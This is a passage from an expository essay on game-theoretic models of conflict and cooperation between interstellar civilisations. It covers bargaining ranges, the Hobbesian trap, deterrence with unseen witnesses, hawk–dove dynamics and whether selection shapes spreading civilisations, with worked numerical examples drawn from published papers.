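Territory can also shift power, because more stars mean more energy for weapons. Each star B concedes makes A stronger and leads to further demands, but Powell describes a later result of Fearon's showing that this doesn't cause war if each concession strengthens A only slightly. A asks for a little more each time, and B always finds giving way no worse than fighting. War requires a concession that makes A much stronger at once. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the concession has to raise A's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. One star among billions would hardly do that, but the first foothold in an empty galaxy might, if self-copying machines could use it to claim the rest.

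Powell adds that war can occur even when power does not shift, because keeping the peace may require each side to stay armed for ever. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if it would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. If each spends 15 units a year out of a combined income of 100, they spend 30 on arms, and at least one would prefer a war that destroyed only 20.

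Civilisations that plan millions of years ahead would have to take this seriously. They would spend much less of their income on arms under defence dominance, where holding a resource costs much less than taking it by force. Sandberg's Foresight Institute talk, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, lists an advantage for defenders, nearly equal technology and scorched-earth threats among the things that could stop war in space.

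### Prizes that cannot be divided

Metal and energy are about as easy to divide as anything could be, so indivisible prizes should be a less common problem between stars than on Earth. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars even on Earth, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should have the Spanish throne. The candidates could have taken turns, but custom and domestic politics ruled that out, and probably nobody suggested it.

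Powell goes further, arguing that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war because the sides can always draw lots for the prize. The loser might refuse to accept the result, but that is a commitment problem. This problem would be severe if a civilisation could not survive without the prize, since it would have nothing to lose by fighting.

Some disputes between civilisations might be about what happens in a territory, regardless of who owns it. For example, one civilisation might be devoted to reducing suffering while its neighbour plans to create suffering. Dividing the stars between them would not settle this dispute. The neighbour could agree to change its plans in return for more stars, but the other side would need a way to check that it had done so.

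### Repeated play with slow replies

In the race for the belt, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. This can change if they face the same choice every year, because each side can keep to the agreed line until the other breaks the agreement, then race every year after that. A side that cheats gains that year but loses the benefits of cooperation afterwards.

How much this threat deters cheating depends on how soon the punishment arrives. With the payoffs from the earlier table, holding to the line earns 50 units a year. A cheat earns 60 a year until the other side finds out and responds, and 10 a year after that. Let δ be the value of next year's metal relative to this year's, and T the number of years before the response takes effect. Cheating does not pay if

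δᵀ ≥ (60 − 50) / (60 − 10) = 0.2.

If both sides discount the future by 1% a year, the threat to punish a breach works for delays of up to about 160 years. News of the breach and the response both have to travel, so the two civilisations can be at most about 80 light years apart. At 0.1% a year, the longest delay is about 1,600 years. For civilisations on opposite sides of the Milky Way, the rate would have to be below 0.001%. Long-lived civilisations might well be that patient, but the rate must also include the chance that one of them collapses for an unrelated reason before the punishment arrives.

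Repetition does not help if one side can eliminate the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However much they care about the future, the threat of later retaliation cannot deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

A finite supply of unclaimed matter can also undermine cooperation. If both sides know which race will be the last, neither can threaten to punish cheating in it, so both will cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the race before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier race. People don't reliably reason this way, as the 100-round experiment at RAND showed. Uncertainty about when the matter will run out also weakens the argument.

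Patience can also make war more likely. A civilisation patient enough to fear punishment centuries from now will also care about being weak centuries from now, which gives it more reason to start a preventive war.

### What would be worth trading

Rivals have another reason to keep the peace if they gain from each other's existence, as trading partners do. But as Borisenko argued, shipping goods between stars would rarely be worthwhile. One kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a large power station produces in five days. Stopping the cargo would take more energy.

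The cost of waiting could be larger still. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a humorous paper with serious economics in it, asks how to calculate interest on goods that travel at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on the ship, so the crew might age only a few years on a voyage that takes a century by the clocks at home. Krugman argues for using the planets' clocks, because the merchant could have left the money at home to earn interest. At 3% a year, a cargo that takes 100 years to arrive must sell for about 19 times what it cost, before any charge for fuel. In the second of two theorems that he calls "useless but true", Krugman proves that competition would equalise interest rates between planets.

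Sending information takes far fewer resources than sending raw materials, and Sandberg expects distant civilisations to trade information or services instead. A civilisation could sell designs, scientific results, art or records of life on its planet. It could also do something in its own territory that its partner values, such as preserving a species or building a telescope.

Neither side can make giving and receiving happen at the same moment, so each has to trust the other. Two civilisations 50 light years apart might both transmit continuously, each on condition that the other does the same. If A stops, B will not notice for 50 years. Even if B then stops at once, its earlier signals will keep reaching A for another 50. A therefore receives a century of information while sending nothing. But B loses little, because transmitting takes few resources and B still has everything it sent.

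Trade of this kind leaves matter just as scarce, but it gives both sides more to lose from war. If future trade is worth 15 units of metal to each side and war would end it, each side's loss from war rises from 10 units to 25. The bargaining range in the belt then widens from 50–70 to 35–85, so a deal is still possible after larger mistakes about the other side's strength. A civilisation could also exchange information for territory. These benefits would shrink if advanced civilisations all discovered the same science and had little left to tell one another.

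Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that civilisations might cooperate even if they can't exchange signals. He starts from a game in which 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Taking is better whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all take and $38 if all give. A player who expects the others to reason in the same way can treat their own decision to give as evidence that the others will give too. Oesterheld argues that civilisations in a very large universe could likewise use some of their resources to promote what distant civilisations value, because this is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are doing the same for them. Civilisations that can never reach one another are not, however, rivals for the same matter. Causal decision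 theory, which counts only the effects a choice causes, rejects Oesterheld's argument and has many academic supporters. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that even if a choice can matter as evidence, agents' decisions are probably much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. A decision to compromise would then be evidence mainly about agents with whom no compromise is needed.

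### A peaceful division can be very unequal

The bargaining range shows which divisions are better than war for both sides, but not which one they will choose. In Fearon's model, when one side can take territory and leave the other to accept the loss or fight, it takes as much as it can without provoking a war. In the belt, A would take almost 70 units. If a war cost B 40 units instead of 10, fighting would be worth nothing to B, and A could take almost all the metal without a war.

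A game devised by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, shows how willingness to risk disaster can have the same effect. At most one of the two players can win, and both may lose. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players' combined payoff differs between outcomes, so the game is not constant-sum. A would like to win but does not much mind if B wins, while B cares only about winning.

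Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose, while surrendering lets player B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk that both lose.

B chooses last, so A must first work out what B will do. Pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60% of 3), passing is worth 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. That would leave A with 1.2 on average (60% of 2). A can get 1.8 by pressing first, or 2 by surrendering, so A surrenders and B wins outright without either side pressing the button.

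A would have preferred that both players pass, which is worth 2.5 to A. But A can't trust B to pass when B's turn comes, so this is another commitment problem. If the players could hold a binding lottery that gave B a 60% chance of winning and A a 40% chance, with no risk of ruin, it would be worth 2.4 to A, and B would do as well as it does by pressing.

B has the advantage because it does not care what happens if it loses. Similarly, two civilisations might dispute a galaxy where the first would be fairly content for the second to settle it, but the second would rather risk destroying it than give it up. An observer would see a peaceful agreement with no waste, and might conclude that the two sides had compromised.

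The threat works only if B would carry it out. If pressing gave B less than a 50% chance of winning, B would do better to pass, and A could safely pass too. B therefore has a reason to exaggerate both its chances and its indifference to ruin, and A may have to decide whether to believe B using decades-old messages.

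## Fear of attack as a rival explanation of conflict

Even if two civilisations were not competing for resources, one might have to decide whether to believe a message the other sent decades earlier, and it may not survive if it wrongly trusts the sender. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes distinguished three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory. The resource-competition model relies on the first. If distrust alone can cause war, plentiful resources would not guarantee peace.

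### The Hobbesian trap

Suppose two civilisations have discovered each other, and each already has all the matter and energy it wants. Each values survival at 10, and attacking reduces its payoff by 1. A civilisation that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing. If both attack, each has an even chance of surviving, so its expected payoff is 5 minus 1, or 4.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
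|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **A attacks** | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

In the race for the belt, each side did better by racing, whatever the other did. Here, A does better by holding back if B holds back, because attacking would lower its payoff by 1. But if B attacks, A does better by attacking too. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one peaceful and one warlike. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they trust each other to help.

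Both sides prefer the peaceful equilibrium, but neither will choose it without enough confidence in the other. If A thinks B will attack with probability p, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) to A and attacking is worth 9(1 − p) + 4p. Holding back is better only if p is below 20%, so a civilisation that put the risk at 25% would attack even a neighbour that had nothing it wanted. B can work this out, which gives B more reason to attack, and A can work that out too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether rational players could multiply a small initial risk in this way. A situation in which each side attacks because it fears the other will attack first is called a Hobbesian trap.

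Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply the trap to first contact. They start from a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetrical game like the one above, this means that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back should expect to do better by attacking. In the table, attacking is then worth 6.5 and holding back 5, so war is risk-dominant there too.

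Two sides that could talk might agree not to attack, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that civilisations around different stars could not reach such an agreement. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a context, so people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. A message from another star arrives without that context, and the distance rules out a conversation on any timescale useful to humans. Each side therefore has to guess the other's intentions, and fear makes it more likely to choose the option that is safer if the other side is hostile. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to humanity's survival, and that knowledge of where aliens live would be dangerous to spread. They do not recommend a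 first strike, which they say "might be premature".

The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 instead of 1, holding back is better up to a 60% risk of being attacked, and peace becomes risk-dominant. If it lowers the payoff by more than 5, holding back is always better. Gains from peaceful exchange have a similar effect. If they raise the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 15, holding back is better up to the same 60% risk, even though attacking still lowers the attacker's payoff by only 1.

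Even odds are also only a way of representing ignorance, and the two sides might know more than that. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* summarises a 2023 paper in which Steven Firth blames the trap on excessive caution by both sides. He argues that humans would know quite a lot about any aliens they contacted, because the aliens would have evolved under the same physics and could hardly have developed technology without cooperating among themselves. But cooperation within a species may be a poor guide to how it treats others, since humans cooperate well enough to build spacecraft and have still driven many other species to extinction.

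### How a little greed can frighten everyone

In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) separate greed from fear. They measure greed by what a player gains from attacking an opponent that holds back, and fear by what it loses from holding back when the opponent attacks. Each player knows its own cost of attacking but not the other's.

Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 10, and the costs of attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 9. One civilisation in nine has a cost below 1 and would attack even if it knew that its neighbour would hold back. A civilisation with a cost of 1.5 would hold back if it were sure that its neighbour would too, but a one-in-nine chance of losing 10 is enough to make it attack. Once everyone with a cost below 2 attacks, those with costs below 3 have reason to, and so on up to 9. In the only equilibrium, every civilisation attacks, although eight in nine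 would have held back if they had been sure that their neighbour would do the same.

The spiral stops if enough civilisations find attacking too costly. If the cost of attacking ranges from 0 to 20, half the civilisations would rather risk being the victim than attack, and only about 9% attack in equilibrium. If nobody gains by attacking, mutual peace is again an equilibrium, as in the first table.

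Fear can turn a small risk of aggression into general war, but without that risk, war is not the only possible outcome. A few civilisations that want their neighbours' resources could create the risk, so scarcity might explain why the first attackers go to war and fear might explain why all the others do. But a few civilisations with a violent ideology would have the same effect, and so would a false belief that such civilisations exist.

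When greed is rare, talking can almost remove the trap. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, each side first announces "Hawk" or "Dove", which takes no resources and need not be true. Civilisations between the most aggressive and the most peaceable say "Hawk". If both sides say "Hawk", they keep the peace, but if only one does, they go to war. The middle group therefore accepts a greater risk of war in return for knowing what the other side will do. The most aggressive and the most peaceable say "Dove". Without the middle group, fear cannot spread from the aggressive to the peaceable, so two civilisations that both say "Dove" usually hold back.

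This works only if both sides understand the two messages in the same way. If Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right about translation, civilisations would have no shared way of interpreting them. They might still learn from each other's behaviour, but a neighbour that has not attacked for a thousand years may be slowly preparing to do so.

### What needs scarcity and what needs only fear

Ou derived the dark forest strategy, which is to hide and to destroy any other civilisation, without assuming that the total amount of matter is constant. A civilisation that fears a growing neighbour has a reason to strike even if it has more matter than it could ever use.

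Scarcity is needed to explain why a civilisation would race for empty territory or attack a neighbour it knows to be harmless. Scarcity and fear also lead to different kinds of attack.

| | Attack for resources | Attack out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Likely target | A neighbour with something valuable, however harmless | A neighbour that might become dangerous, however poor |
| Best result for the attacker | It captures the territory intact | It destroys the other side's ability to strike |
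| Effect of proof that the target is peaceful | Little, and the target may look easier to rob | The motive disappears |
| Effect of abundant resources | The motive disappears | Little |

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, treats fear of attack and competition over resources as separate sources of danger. Naudé expects any advanced civilisation that humans meet to be an artificial intelligence, and gives two arguments that it would be a threat, one based on the dark forest hypothesis and the other on the colonisation of the galaxy.

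Fear of attack could also lead civilisations to war, so a war between them would not show that the resource-competition model was right. To find out, an observer would have to know whether the winner wanted the loser's territory or only to stop it from attacking.

Fear can also make an attack likely even when each civilisation would prefer another to carry it out. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) models situations from Liu's novels as games. In one, a volunteer's dilemma, many civilisations have found the same planet, and any of them can destroy it anonymously. Its destruction is worth v to each civilisation, and any that strikes loses c. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v.

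If c is a fifth of v, for example, each of 100 civilisations has only a 1.6% chance of striking, but the planet has an 80% chance of being destroyed. Finding that 98% of civilisations were peaceful would therefore not show that the planet was safe. However, the game relies on the disputable assumptions that all 100 would feel safer without the planet and that nobody could trace the attack.

### Whether to send signals

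Fear may lead a civilisation to keep quiet, but silence can also arise without fear or scarcity. De Vladar (2012) shows this in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, using a model of civilisations that choose either to listen only or to listen and broadcast. If all of them are friendly, each gains by detecting a signal but would rather leave the effort of sending one to others. The result is an equilibrium in which all of them listen and none broadcasts. If a two-way exchange is worth enough more than detecting a signal, there is also a second equilibrium in which all of them broadcast.

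De Vladar then adds to the model belligerent civilisations that exploit anyone they hear from. Since nobody knows how common these are, or how many civilisations broadcast, the model averages over all the possibilities. The recommended fraction of stars to broadcast to is roughly 2(c + 1)/e, where c is the cost of broadcasting and e is the loss from exploitation, both measured against a standard gain from contact. De Vladar puts the loss at about ten times the cost of the Iraq war. On that basis, humanity should signal to between 10 and 100 of the million or so stars in one detailed survey, assuming all of them are inhabited.

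These numbers deserve little weight. If the loss were a thousand times larger, as it would surely be if humanity did not survive, the recommended number of stars in the whole survey would fall below one. The recommended frequency of broadcasting also rises when broadcasting costs more, and de Vladar finds that humanity should stop altogether once the reward exceeds about a sixth of the possible loss. These odd results arise because the model solves for the frequency at which the average result is the same whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, rather than the frequency with the highest expected gain.

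Staying silent helps only if a civilisation is otherwise hard to find. Noahpinion's *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* points out that Liu's story assumes civilisations are naturally hidden. De Vladar doubts that ours is, since anyone advanced enough to exploit us has probably detected us already or will do so.

### Could an attacker get away with it?

American planners made a similar case for striking first during the Cold War. In 1954 an advance study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten American territory. The argument was that if war was certain to come eventually, and weapons were becoming more destructive every year, an early war would be less terrible. Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) considers why this argument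 lost and whether the same reasons would restrain civilisations around different stars.

Korhonen thinks that a civilisation confined to one planetary system would have the strongest motive to attack, because any neighbour capable of interstellar travel could destroy it, even by accident. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Even if the builders of such a probe meant no harm, their neighbours could not be sure of that.

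In the Cold War, fear of retaliation was a major reason not to strike first, and an interstellar attacker would have a similar fear. It would need to find and destroy every settlement, including small habitats far from the victim's star. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 survivors could become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen calculates little more than 700), which is still very little time for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

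The attacker would also be working from old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. By then the target might have spread to other planets or built weapons of its own. It might also have been much stronger all along, and have sent primitive-looking signals to lure aggressive civilisations into revealing themselves.

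If civilisations were closer together, the victim of an attack would have less time to prepare, but more civilisations would see the attack. Any witness might decide the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone, and the victim's own colonies would be especially likely to. In a 2015 paper that Dam discusses, Chao Yu draws a similar lesson from the dark forest. A hunter who shoots a child may bring other hunters after him, so the safest response to finding another civilisation is to avoid it.

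Korhonen combines these problems in a formula for the attacker's chance of being punished. To escape punishment, an attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid intervention by any capable witness. If it is 95% sure of each, its chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is 34%. By human standards this is a strong deterrent, since analysts think the prospect of losing ten cities would deter the United States or Russia.

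But a frightened civilisation would compare this risk with the risk of doing nothing. If it thought its neighbour had a 40% chance of eventually destroying it, it might prefer an 18.5% chance of punishment. The formula probably also overstates the chance of punishment, because it assumes that retaliation follows every failure. Survivors might be unable to strike back, or too afraid of drawing attention to themselves.

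The argument is also much weaker against an attacker that wants resources. Korhonen assumes that nobody would attack a civilisation too weak to be a threat, since a spacefaring civilisation could get its materials more safely at home. In a contest over territory, weak civilisations would be the most attractive targets, because they hold whole planetary systems and cannot retaliate. Deterrence could therefore prevent many wars caused by fear and still fail to protect weak civilisations from neighbours that want their resources.

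### One neighbour suggests many

The trap has only two players, but a civilisation that found one neighbour would have reason to expect more. Suppose humanity thought there was a 1% chance that civilisations were common and a 99% chance that they were rare. Suppose also that the chance of finding one nearby was 50% if they were common and 0.1% if they were rare. Finding one should then raise the probability that they are common from 1% to about 83%.

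Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that humanity should be less afraid. If many civilisations are nearby and have not attacked us, something may be restraining them. A neighbouring civilisation can reason the same way about us, and if each side concludes that the other is unlikely to attack, both can hold back. In the first table, each side would need to be only 80% confident of this.

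Earth's survival is poor evidence of restraint by other civilisations. Only civilisations that have survived can ask whether others are restrained, so they would all observe a peaceful past however dangerous their surroundings were. An attack might also already be on its way. Even if restraint is real, whether it would protect a newcomer depends on its cause. If civilisations hold back because they fear witnesses, a newcomer that everyone considers a menace might get no protection, since the witnesses would welcome its destruction.

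### When unseen agents may act

Dam examined sixteen works on when one agent should strike another first, nine about civilisations and seven from the wider study of conflict. Ten of them, including Powell's model of preventive war, the game in *A Game of Stars*, and a simulation by Kuusela and Roy, assume a complete list of players. Dam used no sampling rule to choose the works, so the proportion does not show how common the assumption is in the literature as a whole. No civilisation could ever be certain that it had found everyone nearby, and Dam works out how much this uncertainty matters.

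In Dam's main example, A has found B and knows that B will attack it in every period after the first. A can strike B or do nothing, and each strike has a 90% chance of destroying B. A has a 90% chance of surviving a period without an attack and a 0.9% chance of surviving one in which B attacks. It wants to maximise the expected number of periods, out of three, that it is alive to start.

A is certain to reach the start of the first period and has a 90% chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. If it does nothing, B attacks in the second period, and A's chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.009, or about 0.8%. On average, A then reaches 1.91 periods. If A strikes at once, B will probably be gone by the second period, A's chance of reaching the third rises to about 73%, and the average rises to 2.63. A should therefore strike if no other civilisations are present.

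Now suppose that an unseen civilisation, C, is about to destroy B whatever A does. C will then attack A if A has struck B, and protect A if it has not. If C is almost certain to succeed, A can expect only about 1.9 periods after striking, but 2.8 after doing nothing. Striking is better by 0.722 of a period if C does not exist and worse by 0.9 if it does. The two choices are equally good when the probability of C is

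0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

Dam proves that no other belief about unseen agents weakens the case for striking more than this one. If A thinks the chance that any unseen agent will act is at most 44.5%, striking is better whatever A expects such agents to do. Above 44.5%, whether striking is better depends on what A expects them to do.

A chance above 44.5% does not mean that A should hold back. If A thought that C would punish weakness and protect anyone who struck first, striking would be better even if C were almost certain to exist. The same kind of threshold applies to advice to cooperate or to do nothing, and it is always below one half if an unseen agent could be close enough to respond in the next period. An argument about two civilisations therefore cannot settle what either should do if there is an even chance that a third will act, unless every alternative is known to be fatal.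 This counts against using the two-player Hobbesian trap as a baseline, and equally against a simple argument for trust.

The threshold for striking the known aggressor falls to 0.398 over six later periods and to 0.039 over two hundred. Even without enemies, A has a 10% chance of dying in each period, so destroying B can add only about eight periods to its expected life. A powerful protector might keep A alive for all two hundred, and A could lose that protection by making the wrong choice. The steep fall depends on such protectors, because the threshold stays at about 0.47 even over two hundred periods if unseen agents may attack but never help. Over six later periods, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unseen agent needs five periods to respond, though A could never be sure that there was nobody closer.

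Korhonen and Yu both treat witnesses as a reason not to attack, but Dam shows that they can also be a reason to attack. Suppose a strong predator has already found civilisation A and can attack only once. If A strikes B, it reveals itself to a weak predator, which attacks A first and probably fails. The strong predator can't count on A still being there, so it attacks somebody else. In Dam's example, A is alive at the start of an average of 1.97 out of seven periods if it does nothing and 4.87 if it strikes, even though it can't threaten either predator.

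## What evolutionary theory predicts

The agents in Dam's model work out which action serves their goals best, but most animals that fight, threaten or share do no such calculation. They behave as they do because ancestors that did so left more descendants, so biologists can often predict how rivals will act without assuming that they reason. The weaker version of the resource-competition model's second premise depends on a similar process, in which civilisations that want more spread further and so come to predominate.

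### Hawks and doves

Fights between animals of the same species seldom cause serious injury. Biologists often explained this restraint as good for the species, but *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual. The usual textbook version of the model has two strategies. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove displays, but retreats unhurt if the other animal attacks. Two doves have equal chances of getting the resource. The resource is worth V, and injury reduces the loser's payoff by C. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

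| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose V is 50 and C is 100. Among doves, a hawk gets 50 from each meeting while the doves get 25, so hawks spread. Among hawks, each fight is worth −25 on average, so a dove does better by retreating with nothing. The mixture is stable when both do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, this happens when

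−25p + 50(1 − p) = 25(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/2. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C whenever C is greater than V. *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a teaching page on the game, gives another case, in which V is 2, C is 10 and hawks make up 20% of the population.

The average payoff in the half-and-half population is 12.5. An all-dove population would average 25, but it would not last because any hawk that appeared in it would prosper. Selection can therefore preserve a way of competing that leaves everyone worse off.

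More dangerous weapons raise C. The next table keeps V at 50.

| Loss from a lost fight (C) | Share of hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.25% | 23.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 24.9 |

The waste is greatest when a lost fight does as much harm as the prize is worth, because everyone still fights and the injuries cancel the whole gain. Beyond that point, doubling the harm (C) halves the share of hawks and cuts fights to a quarter, so the total damage falls by half. If civilisations had weapons that could ruin the loser of any war, the game predicts that they would compete for scarce resources with very little violence.

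That prediction assumes that a dove can retreat unhurt. A civilisation can withdraw a mining fleet from an asteroid belt, but it cannot easily leave its home planet. If giving way to a hawk means losing 30 units, a dove among hawks gets −30 and a hawk gets −25, so everyone plays hawk even though the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the prize. The game also assumes that two hawks run equal risks. A civilisation that could destroy its rival before the rival could retaliate would risk much less by fighting.

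### Respect for ownership

Animals can avoid nearly all these injuries by fighting for what they already hold and retreating from what another animal holds. Biologists call this the bourgeois strategy. If every animal follows this rule and is the owner in half of its meetings, nobody fights and each gets 25 on average, as in a population of doves.

But unlike a population of doves, this one can resist a hawk. With C at 100, a hawk gets 50 when it is the owner and −25 when it challenges one, an average of 12.5. A dove also averages 12.5, because it shares with intruders as owner and gets nothing as intruder. The bourgeois strategy is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Like the bargains that both sides prefer to war, this division needs no authority to enforce it, but unlike them it doesn't require an agreement.

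In the simple model, a rule that owners should give way to intruders is just as stable as one that favours owners. Biologists have found little evidence of it in nature, perhaps because two animals that followed it would keep changing places. In a laboratory experiment with people, *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) found that possession led to respect for owners, never to the opposite rule. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the resource.

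Civilisations could follow such a rule only if they agreed on who the owner was. The owner might be the first to see a star, announce a claim or land. Settlers might set out for an empty star and arrive 500 years later to find that somebody else landed ten years before them. If both sides think they are the owner, both will fight if they follow the rule.

The rule also works less well for those who never own anything. In the calculation above, everyone is the owner half the time, but a civilisation that arose late, in a galaxy others had already claimed, would always be the intruder. It would still do better to give way than to lose a war, unless it needed more territory to survive.

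When everyone respects ownership, being first becomes very valuable, so the rule may prevent violence but still encourage a race. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, calls this kind of competition "scrambling", in which each competitor tries to reach the resource first and avoids confrontation. He also describes how Pharaoh's ants spread a foul-smelling chemical around food to keep other species away without fighting them.

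### Four routes to cooperation

Selection can also favour helping. Suppose helping takes 2 units from the helper and gives the recipient 10. A tendency to help will spread if, on average, more than 2 units return to the helper or go to others that have inherited the same tendency. This can happen in several ways, and distance affects them differently.

In animals, helping relatives spreads the helper's own genes. With these numbers, evolution favours helping if the two animals share more than a fifth of their genes by recent descent. Full siblings share half and first cousins an eighth, so an animal should help a sibling but not a cousin. Exact copies of a self-copying machine would be like identical twins, so they should help one another too. Civilisations that arose separately would have no common ancestors, so kinship is a reason to expect peace only among settlements from the same world,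 at least until they diverge. Borisenko, however, points out that a home planet loses control of its colonies almost at once and that they can soon destroy it.

Unrelated individuals may help each other in return for later help. Vallstrom imagines four foragers who search different areas. Two of them find plenty, and only one shares her food with a partner who found nothing. Later, when these two find nothing, the partner she kept alive feeds her, while the forager who refused to share starves. With the numbers above, helping benefits the helper if the chance of getting help in return is above one in five. But the partners must stay in contact, which requires the level of patience calculated earlier if they live around different stars. Their luck must also vary. Most stars shine steadily for billions of years, so one civilisation might rarely have a surplus when its neighbour faced a shortage.

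Reputation can make helping worthwhile even if the same two parties never meet again. A civilisation benefits from helping if there is more than a one in five chance that somebody else will hear of it and help in return. Other civilisations might witness an attack, but the attacker could try to hide it. Kent suggests that it could make its victim seem to have destroyed itself, but this would be less believable if several neighbouring species seemed to do so within a short time. Reputation might therefore restrain conquest better than it rewards small acts of kindness, which would be much harder to see from another star.

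Finally, cooperative groups may outlast uncooperative ones. Borisenko makes this the main reason to expect friendly civilisations. Even if cooperation began as a random mutation, planets that defended one another would survive attacks that destroyed isolated ones, and they could wait to build weapons until an aggressor appeared. However, each member would gain by leaving defence to its allies, and slow communication would delay punishment. The argument therefore works only if groups with too little cooperation die out faster than freeloaders spread within the rest. It also requires hostile civilisations to keep appearing. Even then, a group that cooperates against outsiders need not be friendly to them.

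### Does selection act on civilisations?

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those traits. Civilisations that each arise once and die without offspring do not meet these conditions. If the warlike ones died sooner, the survivors would still be more peaceful on average than the original group. This would be a selection effect, a pattern that arises because only agents with certain traits survive, spread or are observed. But a single round of deaths can only remove civilisations. Selection can build up a trait over many generations, as it does in animals, only if settlements found other settlements like themselves.

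In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) argues that advanced civilisations will spread through space, just as life on Earth has spread into every habitat it could use. Only a few members of one species are needed to start such a spread. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples elsewhere, such as in Europe, explored instead. Like Armstrong and Sandberg, Hanson thinks a willing minority would be enough to settle space, as long as society lets it.

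In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson applies evolutionary reasoning to a wave of settlers moving outwards from Earth. He argues that the fastest settlers increasingly dominate the leading edge, provided that settlers vary enough, settlement continues for enough generations, and descendants behave much as their ancestors did. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that all of his assumptions hold for at least 5% of our descendants, which is enough to take the scenario seriously but far from a forecast that it will happen.

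The number of generations needed to cross the Milky Way depends on how far each ship travels. Suppose settlers cross 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, then spend 400 years building before they send out new ships. Each generation takes 500 years, and crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 generations. A type of settler that began as one in a million, but left 10% more descendants than the rest in each generation, would make up half the population after about 145 generations. Freitas cites a similar estimate by the biologist E. O. Wilson that animals' social traits can evolve in 10 to 100 generations, though wholly new behaviour normally takes 1,000 to 10,000.

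If a civilisation sent probes directly to every galaxy within reach, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, most settlements might be only a few generations from home. Over three generations, the same 10% advantage would raise a type's numbers relative to the others by only a third. Selection would have little time to change anything, and the values built into the first probes would matter far more.

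Accurate copying is another obstacle to natural selection. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) argues that artificial beings would face no Darwinian selection and would have no need to mutate. A machine can store digital information with enough redundancy to detect and correct nearly every copying error, so a probe's distant descendants might have exactly the same goals as the original.

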